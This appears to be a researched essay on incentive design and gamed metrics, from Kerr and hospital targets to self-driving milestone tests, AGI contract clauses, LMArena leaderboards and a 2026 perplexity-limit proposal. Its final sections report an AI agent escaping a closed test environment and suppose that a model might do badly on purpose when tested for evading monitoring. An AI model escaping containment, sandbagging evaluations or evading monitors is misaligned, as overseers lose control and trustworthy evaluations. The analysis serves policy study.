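Tesla's board can count FSD subscriptions far more easily than it can judge whether the software drives safely, and its award to Musk rewards subscriptions. The best-known description of this pattern is the title of a 1975 article by the management scholar Steven Kerr, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". Kerr found examples among politicians, soldiers, doctors and orphanage directors. He mainly blamed a fascination with simple, supposedly objective numbers and a tendency to reward the parts of a job that are easiest to see.

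Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, a survey of the economics of incentives, adds two cases from business. Heinz paid its division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers delivered steady growth by changing shipment dates and prepaying for services. Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profit on repairs that customers authorised, and the mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs.

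Kerr was writing about more than pay. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises later writers for reducing the idea of a reward system to bonus plans and neglecting the other ways companies influence behaviour. The criticism applies to Uber, whose engineers had no known bonus for a smooth ride but badly wanted the chief executive's approval. The models below use money, but much of their logic applies to anything people want and a manager can give or withhold.

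### Paying for one task among several

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows formally that the harder an employee's other tasks are to measure, the weaker the case for a bonus on the task the employer can measure. In some conditions the best contract is a fixed wage, even when the employer can measure one task well and the employee would respond strongly to a bonus for it.

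Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

A bonus can make the car less valuable even if it doesn't change how much an engineer works. Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week whatever the pay. Suppose also that the car's value is the square root of the product of the hours spent on ordinary driving and the hours spent on rare hazards, so neither kind of work is worth much without the other. On a flat salary, the engineer spends 20 hours on each, and the value is 20. If a bonus for ordinary driving shifts the split to 35 hours and 5, the value falls to about 13, even though the measured part of the job has improved.

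### How a distorted measure changes the best bonus

A 1992 article by the economist George Baker showed how imperfect proxies lead employees to misdirect their effort, which makes strong incentives less attractive than standard theory implied. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a measure by its distortion and its risk. Distortion is the mismatch between what raises the measure and what raises the true value. Risk is the part of the result that the employee does not control.

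Gibbons sets out a simple version of the model that can be applied to a self-driving project. An engineer puts effort a₁ into ordinary driving and a₂ into rare hazards, written together as the vector a. The work is worth f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ to the company. The company cannot observe that value, so it pays a salary plus a bonus of b for each point on a measure, g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. The engineer's cost of effort is ½(a₁² + a₂²).

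The engineer chooses the effort that maximises b(g·a) − ½|a|², which is a = bg. The surplus is the value of the work minus the cost of the effort. Pay cancels out because it only moves money from the company to the engineer. Substituting a = bg gives a surplus of b(f·g) − ½b²|g|², which is highest when b = f·g / |g|².

Let f = (1, 1), so that ordinary driving and rare hazards matter equally. If the company could pay for true value directly, the engineer would choose a = (1, 1), and the surplus would be 2 − 1 = 1.

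| What the company pays for | Bonus rate b | Effort on driving, hazards | Value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value, g = (1, 1) | 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary driving only, g = (1, 0) | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A measure that improves when hazard handling gets worse, g = (1, −0.5) | 0.4 | 0.4, −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The same measure, with a stronger bonus | 1 | 1, −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | −0.125 |

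Negative effort means the engineer makes hazard handling worse than it would have been without the bonus, as Uber's engineers may have done when they suppressed hard braking. The best bonus rate is lower when the measure is worse. With this measure it falls from 1 to 0.4, and the company gains only a tenth of what was possible. If the rate is above 0.8, the company would do better to pay no bonus.

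The conclusion holds only if the units stay the same. A company that switches from miles to kilometres should cut its bonus per unit, but this does not weaken the incentive. The model also assumes that work on one task does not make the other more tiring, and that the engineer does nothing useful without a bonus. Both assumptions make bonuses look more effective. Many engineers who join a self-driving project want the car to be safe, and a bonus can divert effort they would have put into safety anyway.

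Baker's work also shows that a measure can be closely correlated with the goal and still be a bad basis for pay. Gibbons gives the example of a division's earnings and its company's share price, which may rise and fall together because both follow the business cycle. A manager whose bonus depends on earnings can still neglect the long-term work that supports the share price. Miles per disengagement may likewise have risen alongside safety for years, but its value as a basis for bonuses depends on whether the easiest way for an engineer to raise it also improves safety.

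Noise is a separate reason for caution. In the classic one-task model that Gibbons describes, the best bonus rate is b = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″), where r is the employee's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the noise, and c″ is how fast extra effort becomes more unpleasant. If rσ²c″ is 1, the best rate is 0.5. If the variance then quadruples, the best rate drops to 0.2, because at a higher rate the employee would demand too much salary in return for bearing the risk.

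*The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) offers a counterargument that suits early self-driving work. An employer knows what to ask of an employee in a stable job, but may have to leave those decisions to the employee in an uncertain one. Paying for results may then be the only way to ensure good decisions. Page and Brin could hardly have told Google's engineers in 2009 how to write the software, but they could ask for ten finished routes.

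Milestones create another difficulty because they usually pay nothing below a threshold and the full amount above it. People on real projects can see how they are doing as they go, and Gibbons points out that a team has no further reason to work for the bonus once it has passed the threshold. The economist James Mirrlees showed in 1974 that such a contract can work very well in the simplest model. In that model, a diligent employee almost always clears a low threshold, so bears little risk, but has a strong reason not to slack.

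A team that expects to miss a milestone may gamble. Suppose it will earn a bonus at 100 miles per disengagement. Its existing software will reach 90, while an untested redesign has a 40% chance of reaching 110 and a 60% chance of dropping to 40. The redesign's expected score is just 68, but it is the team's only chance at the bonus. *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* finds that when employees can take such gambles and do not mind risk, the best contract pays in proportion to output.

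### Evidence from sales and hospitals

Incentive pay works well in some jobs. Gibbons cites Edward Lazear's study of a windscreen replacement company that switched from salaries to payment per windscreen. Output rose because people worked harder and because the new scheme attracted and kept productive workers. But few jobs are as narrow as replacing windscreens, where a manager can see whether the windscreen is in place.

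Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a company that sold large software systems to businesses. Its commission rate rose with a salesperson's total sales in a quarter, so a salesperson could earn more from four deals in one quarter than from one deal in each of four quarters. Kwak (2014), in *The Cost of Comp Plans*, reports that the data cover nearly 8,000 deals, averaging about $350,000 each, by 412 salespeople over seven years. Larkin calculated what each salesperson would have earned if a deal had closed a quarter earlier or later, then estimated the extra discounts customers received so that deals would close in the salesperson's best quarter. These discounts cost the company 6 to 8% of its revenue. With about 1,100 deals a year at the average size, that is roughly $23 million to $31 million annually.

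Larkin's estimate covers only the cost of the timing. Kwak acknowledges that the commissions may still have paid for themselves by making people sell more. A reader of Kwak's blog who had spent 25 years in the industry put more blame on executives, who had their own quarterly targets and had to approve the big discounts. Either way, people changed the timing of their work because money depended on the date. A self-driving team with a December milestone has a similar reason to schedule an easy demonstration in December and put off a risky repair until January.

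English hospitals provide evidence on both the benefits and the harm of targets. From 2001 the government published star ratings for health service organisations, based on about 50 kinds of targets, and managers who did badly risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compares the results with those in the rest of the United Kingdom, which did not use the ratings. At the end of March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list for planned hospital admission had waited more than 12 months, compared with 10% of those on waiting lists in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. In English emergency departments, the share of patients who stayed more than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004.

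Some of this improvement was false. Ambulances had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" slower times to less than eight minutes. Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Another hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count towards the target. At least 25 of its patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

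Patient surveys help separate real gains from false ones. The official share of emergency patients seen within four hours was 96% in 2004–05, but only 77% of patients surveyed reported being seen that quickly, up from 69% two years earlier. If the surveys are comparable, the official figure was badly inflated, but hospitals had still become faster. Bevan and Hood say nobody knows how much of the overall improvement was genuine. LSE, Bevan's university, quotes a more positive view from the health policy writer Nicholas Timmins, who has "no doubt" that the regime worked and says waiting times fell "sharply and steadily".

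### Pay for exploration

Salespeople and hospital managers mostly knew how to do their jobs, whereas engineers developing a new technology have to find out what works. *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested pay schemes for this kind of work in a laboratory. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods. They could safely make small changes to the previous manager's strategy, or they could try a new location and a very different product, which might lose money at first but could reveal a much better strategy.

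One group received a fixed wage, and another received half of its profits throughout. The third had an "exploration" contract, which paid half of the profits from the last ten periods only, so early losses did not reduce pay. Chief Learning Officer's *Pay For Performance* reports that 80% of people on the exploration contract finished in the best location, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those who received a share of profits throughout. Manso explained that people paid on profits from the start worried too much about getting it right and explored little.

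The result favours rewarding eventual success over frequent early milestones, and even a flat salary did better than the standard bonus for finding the best location. But the lemonade stand was imaginary, so failure hurt nobody. Self-driving companies can tolerate failed designs in simulation far more than dangerous ones on public roads. Researchers in Shanghai and Singapore registered a replication, *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, which was due to run from March 2025 to April 2026. It uses the same task and three kinds of contract, so it should show how far the original result depended on its participants.

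*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) looked for the same effect in real careers. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, funds selected biologists over long periods and tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder, uses shorter review cycles, asks for results that scientists define in advance, and is less forgiving when they apply for renewal. According to *Make better science* (Guild of Scientific Troubadours, 2009), the study tracked the work of 73 scientists who received HHMI support in 1993, 1994 or 1995, following them through 2006.

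The study compared changes in the output of HHMI scientists over time with those of NIH-funded scientists with similar achievements, giving more weight to those who most resembled the HHMI group. HHMI scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and moved into newer lines of research. HHMI did not assign its funding at random, so it may have chosen scientists for promise that their publication records did not show. Still, the study and the laboratory result together give good reason to doubt that requiring frequent deliverables is the best way to fund a long search.

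### The dispute over ambitious goals

Organisations also set goals with no money attached, and psychologists disagree about how often these do harm. In "Goals Gone Wild" (2009), Lisa Ordóñez, Maurice Schweitzer, Adam Galinsky and Max Bazerman argued that managers overprescribe goals and should treat them like a strong medicine with side effects. They said specific, difficult goals narrow people's attention, encourage risk-taking and cheating, and hinder learning. Their cases included the mechanics at Sears and the Ford Pinto, which had goals for weight, price and launch date and was sold with a fuel tank prone to catching fire in rear-end crashes. Ordóñez and her colleagues also cited an experiment in which people with specific goals for solving word puzzles were more likely to overstate their results, especially if they had narrowly missed the goal.

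Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who had developed goal-setting theory over several decades, replied in the same journal that year. They accused Ordóñez and colleagues of relying on anecdotes and selective citation despite hundreds of studies in which specific, difficult goals improved performance. They also said that researchers already knew the pitfalls and how to avoid them, for example by setting learning goals when a task is new and complex.

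The two sides disagree more about how often goals cause problems than about which problems they can cause. Most experiments on goals use short tasks with a clear score, and under those conditions the evidence strongly favors Locke and Latham's view that goals raise performance. We can learn less from them about a multi-year project whose score omits the most important hazard. The Pinto case fits the multitask model well, though it does not prove that Ford's goals caused its decisions.

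### Improving the test

A company that wants to keep its milestones can first make the test harder to pass with a bad car. The easiest way is to count every attempt, so that a car that completes a route in 2 attempts out of 20 is reported as having a 10% success rate rather than one clean run. Engineers may then avoid difficult streets to keep failures off the record, but they can still practise freely if they declare beforehand which runs will count. The support for this remedy comes more from probability than from field studies.

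Unseen tests prevent engineers from preparing for particular questions. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who in 1989 gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating. She could not have done this without seeing the questions. Knowing the date of a test can also help people prepare for it. Surveys of British doctors found that hospitals commonly brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring emergency waits.

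Bevan and Hood recommend some randomness in monitoring. They compare it to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are switched on. A company that applies this idea to milestone tests has to maintain a large pool of them, because engineers will study any test they have already seen. Theoretical work on opaque incentive schemes finds that uncertainty about what will count reduces gaming but exposes honest employees to more risk.

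A company can also use several measures. In the worked model, suppose it adds an accurate measure of hazard handling, g = (0, 1), to the bad measure, g = (1, −0.5). Bonus rates of 1 on the bad measure and 1.5 on the new one then produce effort of (1, 1) and the full surplus of 1. Such a measure is hard to find. England's star ratings combined dozens of indicators, yet Rowan and colleagues, cited by Bevan and Hood, found no relationship between a hospital's rating and the clinical quality of its adult intensive care. Adding weak measures increases paperwork and can still leave the main hazard out of the score.

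The evidence for independent verification is stronger. Auditors who spot-checked 41 English hospital trusts in 2002 found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Nobody checked the data systematically, and Bevan and Hood suggest that ministers who wanted good results had little reason to look. A self-driving company has the same conflict of interest when the executives who announced a milestone also decide whether the car has met it.

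An outside examiner needs access to logs and video, which costs money and may expose trade secrets. An examiner who depends on the company for future work may also be lenient. Visits to the company can reveal things that data do not. Bevan and Hood cite research on American and Australian nursing homes, where inspectors rarely left without a useful tip from a staff member. Robbie Miller, who emailed Uber's executives days before the Tempe crash, might have given an inspector a similar tip.

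### Changing the payment

Deferred pay gives faults time to appear. If a hidden fault has a 10% chance of appearing in any given month, it has a 92% chance of appearing within two years. A company can hold back much of a bonus for that long and cancel it if the result does not last. Ederer and Manso's results support later rewards, but engineers value money less when they have to wait for it, may leave before they receive it, and can lose it because of other people's mistakes.

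A clawback, in which the company pays first and takes the money back if something goes wrong, is riskier. Pierce's *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* describes a field experiment at 294 car dealerships, some of which received their sales bonuses in advance and had to return them if they missed their targets. Prepayment reduced sales by 5%, which cost $45 million in revenue over four months, and the study links the drop to stronger incentives for gaming. BenefitsPRO's *Motivating salespeople* (2017) reports that at an Indian manufacturer, bonuses that depended on performance beat unconditional ones, but penalties did no better than ordinary rewards. Neither experiment tested clawbacks for fraud or hidden safety faults, and those clawbacks may still be worthwhile. For ordinary targets, it seems better to wait until the result has lasted before paying.

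Gates have a strong basis in theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom call constraints "substitutes for performance incentives", useful when an employer cannot measure performance well. In the worked model, a rule that nobody may reduce hazard handling keeps a₂ from falling below zero. The engineer paid on the bad measure then chooses an effort of (b, 0) instead of (b, −0.5b). The best bonus rate rises from 0.4 to 1, and the surplus rises from 0.1 to 0.5. A gate can therefore prevent the harm that a strong bonus would otherwise do, but it does not make the engineer improve hazard handling.

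A gate that cancels the bonus after any injury gives people a reason to hide injuries, and after the first one, the bonus no longer encourages anyone to be careful for the rest of the year. Serious injuries are also so rare in testing that most dangerous teams would pass. A gate that instead forbids disabling a safety function without outside approval applies to every release, and an examiner can check the software for compliance.

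Managers can use their discretion to reward what a formula doesn't measure. At Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer known for paying by the piece, about half of a worker's pay is a bonus based on how a supervisor rates qualities such as cooperation and dependability. Gibbons notes that courts cannot enforce promises of such bonuses, so the promises work only if the employer values its reputation for keeping them. Levandowski's worry that Google would underpay him shows how this arrangement can fail.

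Managers also have interests of their own. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents’ Behavior?*, studied sales managers at 244 firms who were close to their own quotas. The managers' interest in meeting those quotas explained 13 to 15% of the decisions to keep poor performers or adjust those workers' targets. An executive at a self-driving car company who has promised investors a launch should not be the only judge of whether the engineers have earned their readiness bonus.

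The last option is to make the bonus a small part of pay or drop it. This limits the damage from every kind of distortion, including kinds nobody has thought of. But it also reduces effort somewhat, and a company with modest bonuses may lose engineers to rivals that pay more. A partial solution comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom, who find that an employer should group easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, then use strong incentives only in the first. A company could pay a mapping team for each accurate mile it maps and put the people who look for unknown hazards on a salary. This separation fails if the mapping team can get its bonus by taking time or test cars from the others.

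### A redesigned route test

A redesign of Google's ten-route challenge could combine several of these remedies. Suppose the company wants to pay a milestone bonus when its car needs fewer than one intervention per 1,000 miles in a particular city. It first defines a pool of all the trips its customers are likely to take there, at every hour and in any weather the service would operate in. The engineers then freeze the software and give a copy to an outside examiner, who draws trips from the pool at random. From then on, every automated mile counts, and a trip the team abandons counts as an intervention unless a rule the examiner set beforehand excuses it.

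If interventions occur at random, the formula applied earlier to Google's ten routes gives −1,000 × ln(0.05), or about 3,000 miles without an intervention, for 95% confidence. Ten cars that each drive 200 miles a day would cover that distance in a day and a half.

A rule that allows no interventions will fail many good cars. The examiner can instead allow a few and lengthen the test so that a car at the limit still has a 5% chance of passing.

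| Interventions allowed | Miles needed | Chance of passing at one per 2,000 miles | At one per 5,000 miles | At one per 10,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 31% | 75% | 92% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% | 98% | over 99% |

The longest of these tests would take the ten cars a little over five days, but it is much fairer to a team whose car is five times better than the limit. The examiner must choose the version before the test starts, because a team that could stop at 3,000 miles if all had gone well, and otherwise continue under a more lenient rule, would have more than a 5% chance of passing with a car at the limit.

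Retries need a similar correction. A car at the limit has a 5% chance of passing any one test, but a 64% chance of passing at least one of twenty. The examiner can keep the total risk of a false pass below 5% by allowing a 2.5% risk on the first attempt and halving it for each later attempt. A team can still improve its car and try again, but each retry requires stronger evidence. If the test allows no interventions, the car must drive about 3,700 miles to pass on the first attempt, 4,400 on the second and 5,100 on the third.

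The safety drivers should receive the same pay whatever the result, and the examiner should watch a random sample of video for moments when a driver should have taken over but did not. The company should also require the car's safety functions to pass a check, so that engineers cannot meet the milestone by suppressing braking. It could pay part of the bonus when the car passes and the rest after the car has maintained that performance for a year.

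This test would still miss a great deal. One intervention per 1,000 miles is far too many for a driverless car, since a taxi that covers 50,000 miles a year would need a rescue about once a week. Hesitating at a traffic cone would also count the same as failing to detect a pedestrian. Three thousand miles is far too few to estimate the risk of a fatal crash, and a random sample of ordinary trips may not include rare hazards, such as a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road. The company would have to stage such hazards on a closed track or in simulation, using cases the engineers have not seen. The result applies only to the frozen software, so the next major update may need a new test.

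## Targets and rewards in advanced AI projects

A route test works because a company can define what counts as a trip and an intervention. Developers of the most capable AI models have signed contracts based on goals that are much harder to define. They have also ranked their products and staff by metrics that are easy to collect but only loosely related to what the developers want.

### Contracts that depended on AGI

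In 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI, which planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's rights would not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows this exclusion through the companies' announcements and points out that a contract needs a more concrete definition than the charter's.

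OpenAI also had a reason to declare AGI early, because reaching it would free its technology from Microsoft's licence, while Microsoft had a reason never to accept that it had been reached. According to documents obtained by The Information, the two companies settled in 2023 on a definition under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* adds that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

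The profit test made sense as protection for Microsoft, which would get its return before it lost the technology, and auditors can check a profit. But it was a poor test of AGI, because a company could earn $100 billion from a popular chatbot that needs constant supervision, or build a system that outperforms people at most work and sell it at a loss. The reported wording also required only the ability to generate the profits, so someone would have had to predict them.

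In October 2025 the companies revised the deal. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The panel's verdict would also matter less, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including those developed after AGI. OpenAI's revenue-share payments and Microsoft's access to confidential research methods still depended on the panel, though that access would end in 2030 at the latest. A milestone needs this kind of outside examiner, but the announcement did not name the panel's members or give them a test to apply.

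They never had to apply one. On 27 April 2026 the companies agreed that the payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a cap. Willison and The Decoder both concluded that the AGI clause was gone. Just over four months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its leaders and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia openly invoked the arrival of AGI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Under the old terms, a panel might have had to decide whether AGI had arrived, with a lot of money at stake. The 2030 date doesn't measure progress in AI, but the companies can't disagree about whether it has passed.

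Investors in OpenAI have used conditions that are easier to check. SoftBank, which had held back 60% of its money from Cruise, agreed in March 2025 to put together up to $40 billion for OpenAI, but could cut this to $20 billion if OpenAI did not change its corporate structure by the end of the year. OpenAI made the change in October. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in stages, as OpenAI brought each gigawatt of Nvidia computing systems into use. Neither condition depends on whether the models work well or safely, and the second rewards an input, much as a mileage target does. The second also suited Nvidia, which would be selling OpenAI the chips.

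### Leaderboards for models

AI developers also compete for places in public rankings. On the website LMArena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into ratings. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a second-place rating for one of them, Maverick. That rating belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. The released version came 32nd, TechCrunch reported in *Meta's vanilla Maverick AI model ranks below rivals on a popular chat benchmark* (2025). Meta had labelled the tuned model experimental, so this falls short of cheating, but LMArena complained that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

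Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena before the Llama 4 release. A developer could publish only its best variant's score. If all 27 variants were equally good and the error in each rating had a standard deviation of 10 points, the top scorer's rating would be about 20 points too high on average, and that advantage would vanish in a fresh round of voting. This is regressional error, made larger by retries, as with the ten routes that Google's engineers could attempt as often as they liked.

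Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from LMArena's votes, while 83 models with publicly available weights had together received 29.7%. A developer with more of this data can train its models on the kinds of questions that visitors ask. LMArena disputed parts of the study and defended private testing as a way for developers to learn what people prefer. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which sells competing models, but their main remedy makes sense whichever side one takes. They proposed that a site publish the result of every variant a developer submits, so that the developer gains nothing from one variant's lucky score.

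### Targets for programmers

Managers at some technology companies have ranked employees by how much AI they use. Amazon and Meta both had leaderboards of token use, which they dropped in 2026. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies usually charge by the token. Token use is a reasonable sign of whether employees have tried the new tools. It is a worse target than miles driven, because an employee can climb the ranking by leaving an AI agent to rewrite the same file all night at the company's expense.

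Output is a better target than token use, but two studies from 2026 differ on how much better. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the company did not later revert a larger share of them. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

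The findings are compatible because they concern different stages of the work. The first study is good evidence against one kind of gaming, in which developers meet the order by submitting careless code, but weaker evidence that the company got twice as much useful software. If a developer splits one change into two, the number of pull requests doubles and the share reverted stays the same. Developers also don't revert changes merely because customers have no use for them.

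In the second study, developers did up to about 2.2 times as much coding for each release as before. Some of the extra work may have improved the releases, and some may have been waiting for review, testing or a decision about what to ship. A company that paid for pull requests would have counted all of it as progress.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In late 2026 the leading AI companies began to discuss the opposite kind of target, a score they would agree not to pass. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after one of its AI agents escaped from a closed test environment. On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a measure that all developers could share (Pachocki, 2026).

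Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. To score it, they give it text it has not seen and record the probability p it assigned to each token that came next. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p over all the tokens, and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, and a perplexity of 2, the same as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

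Pachocki published this score for OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5 (2022). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Their analysis, for the AI evaluation organisation METR, covers 13 models tested on text from OpenAI's own code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration may be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admitted it had little test data.

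Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Because he does not know what they will be, he proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would not cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

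A week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. In pay terms, the proposal is a gate that depends on a safety result.

### How a company could meet the limit without limiting capability

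A limit on a model's score gives a company a reason to make that score look worse, the opposite of the incentive a bonus creates. If test questions leak into the training data, a company competing on a leaderboard gains, but a company near a perplexity limit would be worse off because its model would predict the test text too well. To make its score look worse, that company might keep a subject out of pretraining and teach it to the model later.

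*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a simple way to make a capable model score badly on perplexity. A model can be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z, but if it gives every token with a Z a probability of zero, its perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite, because the logarithm of zero has no finite value.

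Auditors would notice that, but a milder version could be enough. Suppose one token makes up a thousandth of the test text, and the model normally gives it a probability of one half where it belongs. If the company trains the model to give it one in ten billion instead, the loss rises by 0.001 × ln(5,000,000,000), or about 0.022. That cancels a year of progress at OpenAI's pace before 2026, while the model loses only one token, which further training could probably restore.

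A company can also change how it divides text into tokens. If a model's total loss on a word is 1.2, its loss per token is 1.2 when the word is one token and 0.4 when it is three. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. A company that wanted its models to look further from the limit could switch to longer tokens. Dividing the loss by the number of characters easily fixes this problem, and OpenAI staff quickly answered that adjusting for the difference would not be hard.

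A much larger gap in the perplexity score is that it describes the model before any of the training that follows pretraining. In reinforcement learning, developers give a model tasks and reward it for good results, which can greatly improve its reasoning and coding. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, made this the first of three objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, his reply to Pachocki on the company's behalf. He compared OpenAI's own loss figures with scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the numbers.

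| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three of Anthropic's models also had nearly identical losses, but their capability scores ranged from 130 to 140. Mowshowitz similarly infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from training after pretraining, because its pretraining score hardly changed. The capability index is Anthropic's own, which calls for some caution, but few people would dispute that o3 could do more than GPT-4o.

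Kaplan's second objection is that developers can worsen the loss with almost no harm to the model. His third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, cites the company's evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. This is another case of the multitask problem, because a company under the limit would move effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning and might end up with a less capable model that is also less safe.

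Companies could also keep improving their methods without using them, creating what Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. A company that held back for a year could apply all of that year's discoveries at once if the limit lapsed, and a rival that had stolen them could do so without waiting.

### Whether a flawed limit is still worth having

Pachocki had already conceded that the measure leaves out later training, that companies' scores would be hard to compare, and that nobody knows how low perplexity can go. He also proposed basing the limits on perplexity together with other measurements, so the objections are strongest against a simpler proposal than his.

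Larsen and colleagues favour even the simple version, in which developers would train no models with lower perplexity for a few months. They expect auditors to catch the worst gaming and think the companies could amend the standard as they learned from it. They still consider this version weaker than other proposals, because today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, though trivial to sabotage, and would rather stop all training until the companies have agreed on rules.

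Kaplan wants to keep sharing loss figures but also track three other things: a capability score for the finished model, the model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies and check models that the public cannot use. These measures come closer to what people fear, but a company can fake some of them as easily as loss figures. It could give the auditors a weakened version of the model. A model might also do badly on purpose if it recognised that its ability to evade monitoring was being tested.

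*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) recommends giving the state of monitoring and AI's share of development work at least as much attention as the usual performance scores. Both are hard to reduce to one number.

A limit on computing power is attractive because computing power can be measured, but such a limit can also miss progress. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses 10²⁶ operations as its threshold for a frontier model.

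In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would instead limit the computing power that companies spend on improving AI. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their work, so in doubtful cases they would count an activity as capability work. The strictest definition would count everything an AI company does. They accept some exceptions, mainly so that companies can use the rest of their computing power for safety research, but each exception gives companies another label they could try to apply to capability work.

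The simplest rule in the exchange comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. Days are easy to count, and a company cannot manipulate them. The company could still argue about whether a model advances the frontier or whether a particular job counts as research.

### What driving has that AI projects lack

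Developers of self-driving cars eventually had a measure of the outcome, crashes per mile. AI developers have no equivalent, because there is no agreed count of serious AI incidents and no agreed unit to divide it by. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, told Axios in September 2026 that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting such incidents, adding "we're not alone in this". On the same day, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI was developing such a policy.

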